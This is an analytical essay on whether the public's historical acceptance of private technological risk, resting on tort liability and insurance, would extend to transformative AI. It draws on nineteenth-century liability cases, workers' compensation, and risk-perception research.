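# Transformative AI and the public acceptance of private technological risk

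## What the question asks

Private firms expose the public to risk whenever they put a new machine, chemical or service into use, and most legal systems deal with that risk after the fact. A company can release a new vacuum cleaner or social network without an official finding that it is safe, but if the product hurts someone, the company answers for it in court. Lawyers call this ex post liability, meaning legal responsibility that courts impose after harm has happened. Innovator autonomy is the accompanying freedom to develop and release a technology without prior public permission.

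By contrast, a drug company in the United States must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it may sell a new drug, and makers of large aircraft need comparable approval from the Federal Aviation Administration. A rule that an activity may not start until a public body has approved it is called prior authorisation. When a product's safety is uncertain, the two systems expose different people to harm. With liability after the fact, the first sign of a defect may be an injury, while prior authorisation makes patients wait for evidence, and some of them go without a drug that would have helped.

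Artificial intelligence mostly falls under the ordinary rule. Most of the American companies that build the most capable models have agreed to let a government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test those models before launch, but a 2026 opinion article in the Washington Examiner calls the commitments voluntary. Whether this arrangement can last depends a good deal on what AI becomes. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock 2026) defines transformative AI as AI that brings on a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, and describes its arrival within ten years as a real possibility. The question is whether the public's reasons for letting private firms launch first and pay for harm later would still hold for a technology with effects that large.

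### How liability and insurance work

Tort law decides when an injured person can recover losses from whoever caused them. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) surveys the economics of its two basic rules. Under negligence, an injurer pays only if he failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability he pays for the harm he causes no matter how careful he was. Courts apply negligence to most accidents and keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as work with explosives.

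In an invented example, a workshop has a one-in-ten chance each year of starting a fire that would do $1 million of damage to its neighbours. Precautions that cost the owner $30,000 a year in time and trouble would cut the chance to one in fifty. Shavell measures the cost to society as x + p(x)h, where x is the cost of care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care, and h the harm. That sum is $100,000 a year without the precautions and $50,000 with them. Strict liability makes the owner face the same sum, since he pays for every fire, so he takes the precautions. He also takes them under negligence if courts treat them as the standard of reasonable care, because he then spends $30,000 and owes nothing if a fire still breaks out.

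Strict liability and negligence can lead to different decisions about whether the workshop opens at all. Suppose it is worth $40,000 a year to its owner. Under strict liability his expected bill is $50,000, so he stays shut. Under negligence he pays for the precautions, opens, and leaves his neighbours with $20,000 a year in expected fire damage. Negligence therefore affects how carefully people do something but has little effect on how much of it they do. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil applies this point to AI in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025). He observes that courts ask whether the driver of a sport-utility vehicle was drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether a lighter car would have done. He expects courts to ask whether AI companies followed established safety practices, but not whether it was reasonable to build such a system.

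Compensatory damages cover the victim's loss. Courts can add punitive damages when the injurer's conduct fell far below what was proper. Shavell finds a sound economic reason for punitive damages chiefly where wrongdoers often escape liability. If a firm that dumps toxic waste at night is caught one time in four, it has to pay four times the harm when caught for its expected payment to equal the harm. This reason doesn't apply to a firm whose accidents everyone notices.

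Liability insurance transfers the cost of a client's liability to an insurer in return for a premium. It can also keep clients careful if the insurer can observe their precautions and charge careless clients more. Otherwise the insurer faces moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care, and will usually leave part of the loss with the client. Josephine Wolff, who studies the insurance of digital risks, has written with a Minnesota law professor that tort law and liability insurance can sometimes substitute for government regulation. Wolff told EconoFact (2026) that insurers had so far suffered few AI losses and that it was an open question whether they would continue to cover the risk.

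All of this assumes that the injurer can pay. An injurer with too few assets to cover the damages is judgment-proof, and he has less reason to be careful or to insure. In Shavell's example, someone who owns $10,000 and buys $100,000 of cover is paying to insure $90,000 of losses that he would never have borne. The incentive to take care weakens as the injurer's assets fall. If the workshop owner has $350,000, negligence still induces him to take the precautions, but strict liability does not. If he has $200,000, neither rule does, because carelessness exposes him to an expected loss of only $20,000 a year and care costs $30,000.

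Weakness of this kind is a standard reason to regulate in advance. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell compares liability with regulation by asking four questions: whether private parties or officials know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether anyone would sue, and what each method costs to run. In an earlier version from 1983, he concludes that societies have broadly chosen sensibly in leaving the typical accident to the courts and directly regulating activities with significant hazards to health or the environment.

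### The case for asking no permission

The most persistent defender of the default is Adam Thierer, a policy analyst now at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. He calls it permissionless innovation. In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2014) argues that experiments with new technologies should be legal unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm, and that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict it. He contrasts this with the precautionary principle, which he describes as the view that innovators must wait until they can prove their products harmless.

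Thierer's main argument is that nobody can foresee how a technology will fail, so people have to find out by trying it, and a society that forbids the trial also gives up the knowledge. He takes this from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who warned in 1988 that demanding "trial without error" would stop people from doing anything and leave existing hazards in place. The losses from such caution are hard to see because they consist of things that never happened. Thierer's favourite example is the internet, which was closed to commercial use until the end of the 1980s. People learned what the restriction had prevented only after it was lifted.

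Thierer applied the argument to AI in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), a post on the technology-policy blog Technology Liberation Front. He wrote that most algorithmic failures will be mundane and hard to predict, so rules written in advance will restrain harmless products and miss the harms nobody thought of. In his view, lawsuits, contract law and product recalls can deal with failures as they appear.

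An argument from learning holds only if somebody survives the error and can correct it. Thierer accepts this and has always allowed an exception, though its wording has changed. In the Technology Liberation Front's *How Much Precaution Is Wise* (2019), he accepted outright bans where a risk is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible *and* potentially catastrophic. He wrote that governments rightly restrict uranium and bazookas on those grounds, but should not ban new AI for fear of a Terminator. He also found permit systems for drugs and large aircraft easier to justify than bans. In the 2022 post on AI, he used a similar list with "or" in place of "and", added direct threats to life and limb, and counted autonomous weapons as meeting the test. The Technology Liberation Front's *The Precautionary Principle* (2022) drops the requirement of high probability and calls the exception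 an "anti-catastrophe principle". In the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview* (2025), the list again uses "and" and requires high probability.

The conjunction matters a great deal for AI. A catastrophe that experts think possible but cannot call highly probable fails the strict version, however irreversible it would be. Under the looser version, its irreversibility might be enough. In the Technology Liberation Front's *Existential Risk & Emerging Technology Governance* (2020), Thierer granted that binding law will still be necessary where the scope, severity and probability of a threat to human survival are real. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), he called for continuous coordination among countries, developers and professional bodies. But he has placed few threats in this class.

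One can defend the default without Thierer's libertarian premises. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, accept that precaution is sometimes warranted. They ask for a stronger justification the more a measure restricts people because of anticipated harm, burdens companies for what malicious users do, or bypasses the normal democratic process. Their practical objection is that rivals and freely downloadable models follow the leading systems within months, so banning a release gains little time. They would instead put the effort into protecting hospitals and power grids and improving the screening of synthetic DNA orders.

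Winter and Bullock share much of this suspicion of early regulation, and they reject licensing on the FDA model. But they think enthusiasm for a pure market approach usually depends on an unstated assumption that AI will have only modest capabilities. Few people would let private buyers acquire nuclear weapons freely, and a general-purpose technology of comparable military importance would not get that freedom either. If Winter and Bullock are right, the disagreement over permission is partly about how powerful AI will be.

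### The argument under test

The default supposedly rests on a tacit social bargain in which the public tolerates innovators' autonomy in return for general benefits and redress for harm. Whether industrial societies ever made such a bargain is a historical question. The argument that AI upsets it has four steps.

1. The public tolerated innovator autonomy because the harms that came with it were diffuse, bounded and compensable.
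2. Tort law and insurance work only within those conditions.
3. Transformative AI threatens harms outside them.
4. So the old grounds for tolerance do not cover transformative AI.

Earlier work covers parts of this question. In *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, Beckstead and Ord (2014) told the British government that the risks of new technologies had historically been small compared with their benefits, but that unprecedented risks to large parts of the globe or to human survival might be an exception. Kolt (2024) argues that the organisations building AI underinvest in safety partly because they are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm AI causes.

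The word "diffuse" has two meanings. It can mean that a harm is spread thinly, as when a bank overcharges a million customers by a dollar each. The courts fail to remedy this kind of harm, because no customer will spend hundreds of dollars on a lawsuit to recover one. It can also mean that harm falls in many separate and mostly independent events, such as car crashes. Each crash may be ruinous for the people in it, but it does not set off the next. From here on, "diffuse" has this second, statistical sense.

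Independence makes such harm insurable. If 10,000 drivers each have a one per cent chance of causing a $20,000 loss in a given year, the insurer expects about 100 claims and will rarely see fewer than 80 or more than 120. It can therefore collect roughly $2 million in premiums with some confidence. If instead a single fault in shared software has a one per cent chance of hitting all 10,000 cars at once, and otherwise hits none, the expected loss is still $2 million. But in most years the insurer pays nothing, and in a bad year it owes $200 million.

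Bounded harm has a worst case limited in size, place and time. A kitchen fire may gut the house and damage the one next door, but it is out by morning. LSE's *Risky Business* reports that Read and colleagues draw a similar line. They would let the precautionary principle settle an issue only where harm is systemic and could end in total and irreversible ruin, not where it is local and does not spread.

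A harm is compensable when money can repair the loss and there is a solvent payer, a living claimant and a working court. The legal essay *Irreparable Injury and the Limits of the Law of Torts* gives a snapped walking stick as the easy case, because the owner can buy another with the damages. A severed leg is different, because an artificial one does not put the victim back where he was. The leg example also complicates the argument's second step. Negligence law routinely deals with serious bodily injury, so courts have always awarded money for losses that money does not repair. Compensability must therefore be a matter of degree, and the claim about AI has to be that some of its harms are far less compensable than these, to the point where no claimant or court remains.

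Harm is irreversible when no later action can undo it, as when a house fire burns the only copies of a family's photographs. Irreversible harm overlaps with harm that cannot be compensated, but some irreversible harm can be compensated. Nobody can restore a crushed car, but its owner loses little if paid the price of an equivalent one.

The steps can fail separately. If the public tolerated risky industries out of ignorance, or because it had no say, the first step is false and there were no grounds to lose, though a gap in redress could still exist. The second step may be too strong if legislatures can extend liability to harms it doesn't now cover. The third depends on which harms from advanced AI one has in mind, since many look like ordinary accidents, and on how likely the others are. Even if all four steps hold, it does not follow that governments should forbid or license transformative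 AI. Someone who accepts them can still defend innovator autonomy on other grounds, such as the size of the benefits or Thierer's argument from learning, but has to make that case.

### Two ways for a bargain to break

The claim that AI would "break" the bargain could mean two things. One is that the public stops accepting the risk, which is a fact about attitudes and politics that surveys, elections and statutes can reveal. The other is that the public loses its reason to accept the risk, which depends on the harms and the institutions accountable for them. Either can happen without the other, because people can be mistaken about whether they have reason to accept the risk.

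Villagers living below a privately owned dam could lose their assurance of redress, because the owner let the insurance lapse and moved the company's assets abroad, and still feel as safe as before. Thierer worries about the opposite case, in which public acceptance collapses although the technology still does far more good than harm. He gives as examples Japan's turn against nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident and the long resistance to Golden Rice, a crop engineered to relieve vitamin A deficiency. His reading of these examples is disputable, particularly for nuclear power, but the pattern he describes is possible.

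The four steps concern the public's reasons for acceptance, but acceptance itself already shows signs of strain. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development indefinitely, create a new federal department and set prison terms of up to 20 years. Thierer and Nicholas Thielman, in the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), condemned the bill as an unprecedented expansion of state power, but conceded that pundits, the press and policymakers were now openly discussing many of Sanders's ideas. Three months earlier, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Thierer had observed that the range of respectable opinion on AI policy had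 shifted several times in a remarkably short period. A bill and a change in elite conversation are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks, and they don't show whether its old reasons for acceptance still hold.

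## Whether industrial societies ever struck such a bargain

An American judge once wrote down something close to the social bargain. In January 1873, in *Losee v. Buchanan*, New York's highest court decided a dispute over a steam boiler that had exploded at the Saratoga Paper Company and crashed through several buildings owned by a neighbour, Harvey Losee. Losee argued that this was a trespass like any other, so the people who ran the boiler owed him damages however careful they had been. Judge Earl rejected that argument, and all his colleagues joined him.

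Earl reasoned that anyone who belongs to a civilised society gives up some natural rights and gains more than he loses, because everybody else gives up the same ones. "We must have factories, machinery, dams, canals and railroads," he wrote, and an owner who manages them properly is not responsible for the damage he does by accident. The neighbour's compensation is his share in the general good and his right to put the same things on his own land.

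Neither kind of compensation depends on whether a person was harmed. Losee's share of the general good, perhaps in cheaper paper, was no larger than that of a customer fifty miles away whose buildings were undamaged. The right to install a boiler had some value to a man with land and capital, but none to his lodger or to a passer-by. Earl nevertheless applied the same reasoning to people on the highway, who in his view accept the risk of injuries that are nobody's fault.

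Earl's exchange also differs from the social bargain under test, because in his version the general benefits replace redress, rather than accompanying it, unless somebody has been careless. The jury had found the paper company negligent but cleared Buchanan and Bullard, two men whom Losee had sued along with it, and the appeal concerned those two. Feldman's *Explosive Liability*, an essay on the law of dynamite, describes the company itself as escaping liability, but Earl reports that the jury found against it. Earl's passage on civilised society therefore settled only whether Losee could also collect from the two men without proving them at fault.

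Earl cited no vote or statute by which the public had accepted these terms, and relied mostly on earlier judgments. An 1849 judgment was awkward for him because the same court had made a canal company pay, without proof of negligence, for blasting that threw rock against a house. Earl replied that rock was bound to fly when the company blasted, whereas the boiler had burst by accident. He added that American courts had never made anyone pay for an escaped fire without proof of negligence. He also thought it illogical to protect a neighbour's buildings more strictly than the neighbour's body, since a person hurt in the same explosion would have had to prove fault. Earl used the social contract to justify a rule that he believed the courts already followed.

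### The opposite answer in England

One recent decision stood in Earl's way. John Rylands, the owner of a large English textile mill, had hired a contractor to build a reservoir. In 1860 the water broke through disused mine shafts and flooded the working coal mines of Thomas Fletcher, who had to abandon them. Nobody showed that Rylands himself had been careless, and English law at the time did not make him liable for his contractor's carelessness. The first court to hear the case found in his favour.

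In 1866 a higher court reversed that decision. Justice Blackburn wrote for six judges that a person who brings onto his land something likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". The House of Lords, the final court of appeal, agreed in 1868, and Lord Cairns confined the rule to "non-natural" uses of land. Rylands v. Fletcher became a leading authority for strict liability, which some scholars now want to extend to AI. Earl rejected its rule as "in direct conflict with the law as settled in this country".

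Judges in England and New York gave opposite answers within five years of each other, though England depended on mills and reservoirs at least as heavily. If industrial life carried a tacit agreement about accidents, the judges disagreed sharply about its terms.

Shugerman (2000), in *The Floodgates of Strict Liability*, follows the historian A. W. Brian Simpson in tracing the English rule of strict liability to fatal dam failures. In 1852 a dam failed in Yorkshire and killed 78 people. Parliament ordered safety works and annual inspections, and let local magistrates lower the water if they saw danger. In 1864, while Fletcher's case was still in the courts, a reservoir belonging to the Sheffield waterworks collapsed at night and killed at least 238. Parliament appointed commissioners to settle the claims, and the Lords insisted on wording that made clear no victim had to prove negligence.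 A general bill to impose strict liability for burst reservoirs failed in 1867, but a year later the Lords, sitting as judges in Fletcher's case, reached much the same result. Simpson's evidence is circumstantial because none of the judges mentioned the disasters.

### Whether American courts subsidised industry

Earl's opinion is often cited to support a darker account of the period. In *The Transformation of American Law* (1977), the historian Morton Horwitz argued that judges had replaced an older law of strict liability with a weak form of negligence to help young industries grow. When a firm doesn't pay for the harm it causes, its victims subsidise it by bearing part of its costs. The workshop owner who took reasonable precautions but left his neighbours with $20,000 a year in expected fire damage received such a subsidy.

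Some judges came close to admitting it. In New Hampshire, also in 1873, Chief Justice Charles Doe wrote that strict liability would penalise careful efforts "to rise above a condition of barbarism". In 1886 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court heard the case of J. Gardner and Eliza Sanderson. Water from a coal mine had fouled their brook in Scranton. Feldman recounts that the fish died, the pipes corroded and the water became unfit for household use. The court worried that a ruling for the Sandersons might stop mining altogether, and held that "trifling inconveniences to particular persons" must sometimes give way to the needs of a great community.

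Gary Schwartz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, thought Horwitz had relied too heavily on a few striking opinions. For a 1981 article, he read every tort opinion that the supreme courts of New Hampshire and California issued in the nineteenth century. In 1989 he added every such opinion from South Carolina, Maryland and Delaware up to 1860, partly because California had almost no decisions before that date. *The Torts History Scholarship of Gary Schwartz* (Rabin 2002) describes his findings.

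Schwartz disputed both halves of the thesis. He could not find the strict regime from which judges had supposedly retreated, either in the New Hampshire decisions of 1800 to 1850 or in the older cases on which Horwitz relied. He also found that negligence was not weak. Victims whose own carelessness had contributed to an accident recovered nothing, but judges were notably reluctant to dismiss claims on that ground and usually left the question to the jury. Courts held railways to an even higher standard towards their passengers. Schwartz concluded that judges meant careless industry to pay for the harm it caused, with two exceptions, injured employees and people harmed by the government. The historian Peter Karsten likewise denied in 1997 that negligence plaintiffs had faced new obstacles, according to notes in Open Casebook.

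Schwartz's choice of states weakens his conclusion a little. He left out New York, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania because he thought earlier historians had relied on them too much, and California, which he included, industrialised late. His sample therefore has few places where a court might have had a large coal or iron industry to protect, as the Pennsylvania judges did when they ruled against the Sandersons.

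Rabin accepts most of Schwartz's reading of the opinions, but his deeper objection is that a study of opinions cannot include the suits that nobody brought. For most of the century, a person hurt by a defective ladder usually had no claim against the manufacturer unless he had bought the ladder directly from it. Governments and charities had immunity. Trespassers and social guests could recover little from a careless landowner, and victims of pure emotional shock almost nothing. Lawyers knew these rules and didn't waste their clients' money on such suits. Abraham and White, in *The Transformation of the Civil Trial*, add that until after 1850 American courts almost never let the parties to a civil suit testify. An injured man without another witness often had no evidence to offer.

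A weaker version of the subsidy thesis still holds. Judges excluded large groups of people from the system of redress they were building, which saved firms as much money as taking away existing claims would have. They did not dismantle a generous earlier system, since there is little sign that one existed.

### Johnstown and the count of the states

Textbook writers long treated the American rejection of Rylands as proof that negligence was the prevailing standard of liability in the industrial age, but most of them relied on the same few courts in the Northeast. Shugerman checked the claim by sorting 32 states and the District of Columbia into four groups, based on how their courts treated the case from the mid-1880s to the early 1910s.

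| Group | What put a state in it | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting: 15 states and the District of Columbia | An approving citation of the strict liability rule, with no remark that American courts generally disapproved and no later case in the period casting doubt on it | California, Illinois, Indiana, Iowa, Kansas, Maryland, Massachusetts, Minnesota, Montana, Ohio, Oregon, South Carolina, Tennessee, Vermont, Wyoming |
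| Leaning: 9 states | A similar rule for "artificial" or "non-natural" activities, or general approval in spite of a case or two the other way | Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Louisiana, Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania, Utah, Wisconsin |
| Wavering: 5 states | Movement between acceptance and rejection for much of the period | Missouri, New Jersey, New York, Texas, West Virginia |
| Rejecting: 3 states | An explicit rejection of the rule, or a statement that most American states had not adopted it | Kentucky, New Hampshire, Washington |

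Three-quarters of the states he classified were thus accepting the rule or leaning towards it during what historians had called the era of fault. His test for acceptance is a little stricter than the one implied in the torts scholar William Prosser's earlier survey. Prosser counted Missouri as accepting, for example, but Shugerman moved it to the wavering group because its judges expressed doubts in 1898. Still, Shugerman counted citations, and citing Rylands with approval did not oblige a court to apply it to the next factory. The tally also doesn't show how many victims collected money.

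Shugerman attributes the change to a dam failure. In 1879 the South Fork Fishing and Hunting Club, whose founders included the industrialists Andrew Carnegie and Henry Clay Frick, bought an old dam above Johnstown, Pennsylvania, to make a recreational lake. The club rebuilt the dam without consulting engineers. In 1880 an engineer warned that the dam had a large leak and no pipe for lowering the water, but the club's president ignored him. On 31 May 1889 the dam gave way in a storm, and twenty million tons of water destroyed the town and killed more than 2,000 people.

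Most of the compensation came from charity. The flood did $17 million of damage to property. The public gave nearly $4 million in cash, while the club's wealthy members gave trivial sums. Several families and businessmen sued the club, and all lost. Two months after the flood, the *American Law Review*, one of the country's most influential legal journals, blamed judges who used the negligence rule to keep such cases from juries, and it recommended *Rylands* as the remedy.

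The public was probably wrong to blame the requirement to prove fault. A county commission had already found the owners culpable for leaving the dam insecure, and an engineering journal had called its construction negligent. Shugerman thinks the main obstacle was the club's corporate form, which made it hard for victims to reach the members' personal wealth. Under strict liability, the survivors would not have had to prove carelessness, but any judgment would still have been against the club, not Carnegie.

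Courts still moved towards strict liability after the Johnstown flood. In 1891 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court made Carnegie's company compensate a neighbour of its coke ovens without proof of negligence, even though he had bought his land next to the ovens and had helped to build some of them as a contractor. Three of the judges had ruled for the coal company against the Sandersons five years earlier. One of them, Judge Clark, had written that opinion, and his home was near Johnstown. The court now described the manufacturer as a man "serving himself in his own way", with no claim to special protection. A month before the flood, Ohio judges had required proof of fault in a boiler explosion case, but in January 1891 they held a coal company strictly liable for flooding.

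The Pennsylvania judges did have a legal ground for treating the two cases differently. They said that digging coal was a natural use of land and that turning it into coke was not. Shugerman infers the flood's influence from the dates and from the change in the judges' tone.

By Shugerman's dates, five of the fifteen accepting states had accepted Rylands before the Johnstown dam broke, and at least six of the nine leaning states had begun to move toward it, so the flood cannot have started the movement. Local disasters may partly explain the head start. In California, gold miners washed away hillsides with high-pressure water, which choked the rivers with debris and worsened floods downstream. A large dam collapsed there in 1883, and in 1884 a federal court granted farmers an injunction against the miners. Floods struck Los Angeles in 1884 and February 1886, and the state's supreme court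 adopted Rylands the following month. But Shugerman offers no comparable disaster for Illinois or Iowa, which adopted the rule at about the same time.

He also weighs three rival causes:

- **Growing cities.** The first two states to accept the rule, Massachusetts and Minnesota, used it against hazards of crowded streets, such as ice sliding off steep roofs. Yet New York and New Jersey were urban too, and resisted it until the 1890s.
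- **Business cycles.** Judges might be expected to protect industry in hard times, and most of the early rejections date from the 1870s. But New York and New Hampshire rejected the rule months before the financial panic of 1873, and states went on adopting it in the depression of the 1890s, when unemployment passed 18 per cent.
- **Populist politics.** Congress began to regulate railways in 1887 and passed the Sherman Antitrust Act in 1890, which suggests a general mood. But among the states that voted for the pro-business William McKinley in 1896, fourteen kept to the rule and four rejected it.

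The three causes may still have worked together despite these objections, and Shugerman treats them all as background conditions, with the disasters as the trigger. He puts more weight on judicial elections. Fifteen of the nineteen states that switched to elected judges between 1846 and 1860 accepted Rylands or leaned towards it, whereas federal judges, who hold office for life, mostly ignored it. The comparison is suggestive at best. Most states elected their judges by then, so almost any widely accepted rule would show the same pattern, and the appointed judges of Massachusetts were the first to accept Rylands and never wavered.

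Acceptance of the Rylands rule didn't last everywhere. New Jersey began to reject it again in 1903, and New York judges stopped citing Rylands after 1908. By 1922 the Pennsylvania court had returned to the reasoning of its Sanderson decision. But other states adopted the rule in the same years, so it remained the majority rule.

### The explicit bargain over factory injuries

Workers were the most exposed to industrial machinery and the least able to sue over it. By Feldman's figures, injuries at work killed or laid up for at least a month about one American worker in fifty each year in the late nineteenth century. An employer had three defences to a claim, which lawyers came to call the unholy trinity: the worker had assumed the ordinary risks of the job when he took it, his own carelessness had contributed to the injury, or a fellow worker was at fault.

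Schwartz and Rabin disagree about why judges protected railway passengers but not railway workers. Schwartz guessed that judges saw passengers as people like themselves and pitied sailors, who also did well in court, but had no such feeling for railwaymen. Rabin finds this strained, because a railwayman hit by a train in the street would have had an ordinary claim. In his view, judges saw the injured employee as a party to a contract whose wage already covered the usual dangers of the workplace, including his workmates' mistakes, so they saw no need for a tort claim.

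So the judges already believed that workers had made a bargain. Most workers probably had little say in it. A brakeman could not make a railway accept liability for other employees' negligence as a condition of taking the job, and other railways offered the same terms.

In the 1910s state legislatures replaced this imaginary bargain with a real one, workers' compensation. An injured employee gave up the right to sue his employer for negligence, and so lost the chance of full damages, including damages for pain. In return he received a fixed payment, usually a fraction of his lost wages, whoever was at fault. The employer gave up the three defences and could no longer avoid paying by showing he had been careful, but his bills were smaller and more predictable.

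A hypothetical case shows why both sides could gain. A worker loses $1,000 in wages through an accident. If he sues, he has a one-in-four chance of recovering the full amount, perhaps two years later, and his lawyer keeps a third of any award, so the claim is worth about $167 to him on average. A scheme that pays half his lost wages gives him $500 within weeks. His employer pays more on the average accident but avoids the occasional ruinous verdict and can buy insurance at a steady price. The employer may also expect the old defences to fail eventually. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank that campaigns against the growth of lawsuits, dates their erosion to the late nineteenth century, before the new laws.

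The exchange met resistance in the courts. New York passed a compulsory workers' compensation scheme for dangerous trades in 1910, but in *Ives v. South Buffalo Railway* (1911) the state's highest court struck it down, holding that the constitution did not allow the legislature to make employers pay for injuries that were not their fault. The next day a fire at the Triangle shirtwaist factory in Manhattan killed 146 garment workers. New York's voters amended the state constitution in 1913, and the legislature passed a new law. Many other states avoided the constitutional problem by making their schemes optional and denying employers who stayed out their old defences against injured workers' lawsuits.

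The US Supreme Court upheld New York's new law in 1917, in *New York Central Railroad v. White*. The justices reasoned that each side had received something for what it gave up, and they doubted whether a state could abolish the worker's right to sue without providing an adequate substitute. Earl had required no such substitute for Losee beyond the general good. Goldberg's (2005) constitutional history of the right to redress discusses the two compensation cases together, under a heading about due process as both a ceiling and a floor.

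Even this bargain was made collectively by unions, employers and legislators, and individual workers could not decline it in states where it was compulsory. Early laws commonly left out farm labourers and domestic servants, who had little influence in the negotiations. Still, people debated the terms in public and wrote them down, and voters could punish the politicians who had agreed to them. Governments later made similar trades in compensation schemes for nuclear accidents and vaccine injuries.

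### Agreement, imposition or revision

The history so far is consistent with three explanations of why industrial societies put up with private risk. The public may have tacitly agreed to it, judges may have imposed it on people too weak to object, or the rule may have lasted in each place only until a disaster showed how much harm it allowed.

The best evidence for a tacit agreement is that people did not demand an end to dangerous industries. After Johnstown, the public blamed the club's members and lawyers argued over who should pay for burst dams, but Americans kept building dams and buying the products of mills and mines. Political philosophers dispute whether going along in this way amounts to consent. As history, though, an unrecorded agreement explains very little when its terms varied so much. Earl thought that Losee had received his compensation through the general good, while the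 English Lords would have let a man in his position collect damages. The rule also varied among American states, and in Pennsylvania it changed within five years.

The view that judges imposed the risk explains the treatment of workers much better. Employees never voted for the unholy trinity. Judges derived it from a theory of contract and applied it to people who could not negotiate, and in its first decades the rules of evidence usually kept an injured man from telling a jury what had happened. This view explains the rest of tort law less well. Schwartz found that some judges let strangers and passengers recover damages from railways, and elected judges in most states later adopted a rule that industrialists disliked.

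The evidence suggests, with some qualifications, that societies revised their liability rules after disasters. English judges adopted strict liability after the Sheffield flood, California's after its floods, and Pennsylvania's after the Johnstown flood. New Yorkers amended their constitution after the Triangle fire, though the campaign for workers' compensation was already under way. But a disaster did not always produce a new rule. In 1912 a judge in the state of Washington counted at least 81 sizeable dams that had burst in the roughly twenty years after Johnstown, yet his court, which had earlier rejected the strict liability rule in Rylands, still did not adopt it. Change seems to have depended on a disaster with many deaths, an identifiable and wealthy owner, and survivors who received nothing.

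This complicates the first step of the argument about AI, the claim that the public tolerated innovator autonomy because the harms were diffuse, bounded and compensable. Earl and Doe gave a different reason, that society needed the machines. But the pressure to change the rules was greatest when the harm met none of those three conditions, because a single accident had killed hundreds or thousands of people and nobody compensated the victims. It looks as though most people had no reason to ask about the rules while the conditions held, rather than having accepted the conditions as terms of a bargain.

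## Diffuse harm and what the public will accept

Cars killed between 40,000 and 50,000 Americans a year in the 1980s, and driving remained an ordinary part of life. Nuclear power has killed far fewer people, yet the Fukushima accident of 2011 turned much of Japan against it. This suggests that people tolerate a technology when its victims die separately, but stop tolerating it when many people suffer at once. The history of the burst dams also suggests this, since judges and legislators tended to change the rules after disasters.

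But cars and reactors differ in other ways. A driver chooses to drive, controls the car, has known cars since childhood and needs one to get to work. Someone who lives near a reactor usually had no say in where it went, cannot operate it and may not understand it. Any of these differences, rather than the number of people who die at once, could explain the contrast. Researchers have tried to separate their effects since the late 1960s, first with accident statistics and then with questionnaires.

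### Inferring acceptance from behaviour

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr proposed using the level of risk the public already lived with to estimate how much it would accept. Economists call this inference revealed preference, because they treat what people do as evidence of what they want. Starr assumed that national accident records show which risks a society is willing to bear, and that its preferences last long enough to guide decisions about new technologies.

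Starr began with miners, whose accident rates rose roughly with the cube of their wages. He then estimated the death rate and the dollar benefit per person of several activities, sorted them into voluntary and involuntary ones, and saw the same cubic pattern in both groups. If the pattern holds, people who receive twice the benefit will accept eight times the risk. From the gap between the two groups, he thought the public would accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. He also suggested that people judge a risk against the death rate from disease, because the risk of some activities had fallen to about that level as nearly everyone took them up.

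Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeated the analysis with Starr's own data and could not reproduce his neat results. Because a miner's wage pays mostly for his work, they subtracted a basic $2.00 an hour and found that risk rose almost linearly with the remainder. For voluntary activities, risk rose with the 1.8 power of benefit instead of the cube. The involuntary group contained only four categories: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, and without them the other three implied roughly a sixth power.

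The refitted curves also crossed, so the data gave no fixed ratio between voluntary and involuntary risk. Even the individual points were uncertain. Starr put the benefit of electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, but another reasonable method gave $100. Otway and Cohen still believed that personal control and the chance to avoid a risk matter a great deal. They noted that Starr had hedged his findings properly, and that others had turned them into something like laws of behaviour.

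Starr compared average death rates, which are the same whether 1,000 people die one at a time or all in one accident. Even with better data, this comparison could not have shown whether people prefer diffuse harm.

Starr's method also cannot distinguish acceptance from lack of choice. He classed motor vehicles as an involuntary risk, with some reason, since a worker in a town without buses has to drive and a pedestrian can be run over whether or not he owns a car. Otway and Cohen point out that while car travel grew about sevenfold, disposable income grew about fourfold, so many people may have started driving simply because they could afford to. They could choose a car, but not a road system with half the deaths. Judges had made a similar leap when they inferred from a railwayman's wage that he had accepted the risk of his workmates' mistakes.

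### Asking people directly

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues asked people directly about the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles and vaccinations to handguns and nuclear power. Their 76 participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic organisation, and their husbands. Some participants rated each item's benefit to society and others rated its risk of death, giving the lowest item a score of 10 and scaling the rest against it.

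Everyone then judged whether each risk was acceptable at its present level and, if not, how many times safer the activity would have to be. The instructions described an unacceptable risk as one that called for serious action, such as legislation. Finally, the participants rated each item on nine seven-point scales. One scale, which runs from risks that kill people one at a time to risks that kill large numbers at once, comes very close to the statistical sense of "diffuse".

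In half of all judgements, participants said the activity should be safer, and in only 40 per cent did they say its risk was acceptable. People who drove, flew and used electricity did not, on the whole, approve of the risks that would count as acceptable under Starr's method. There was more support for Starr's idea about benefit. People tolerated somewhat more risk from technologies they thought more beneficial, though the correlations were modest, at 0.42 and 0.31 in the two groups.

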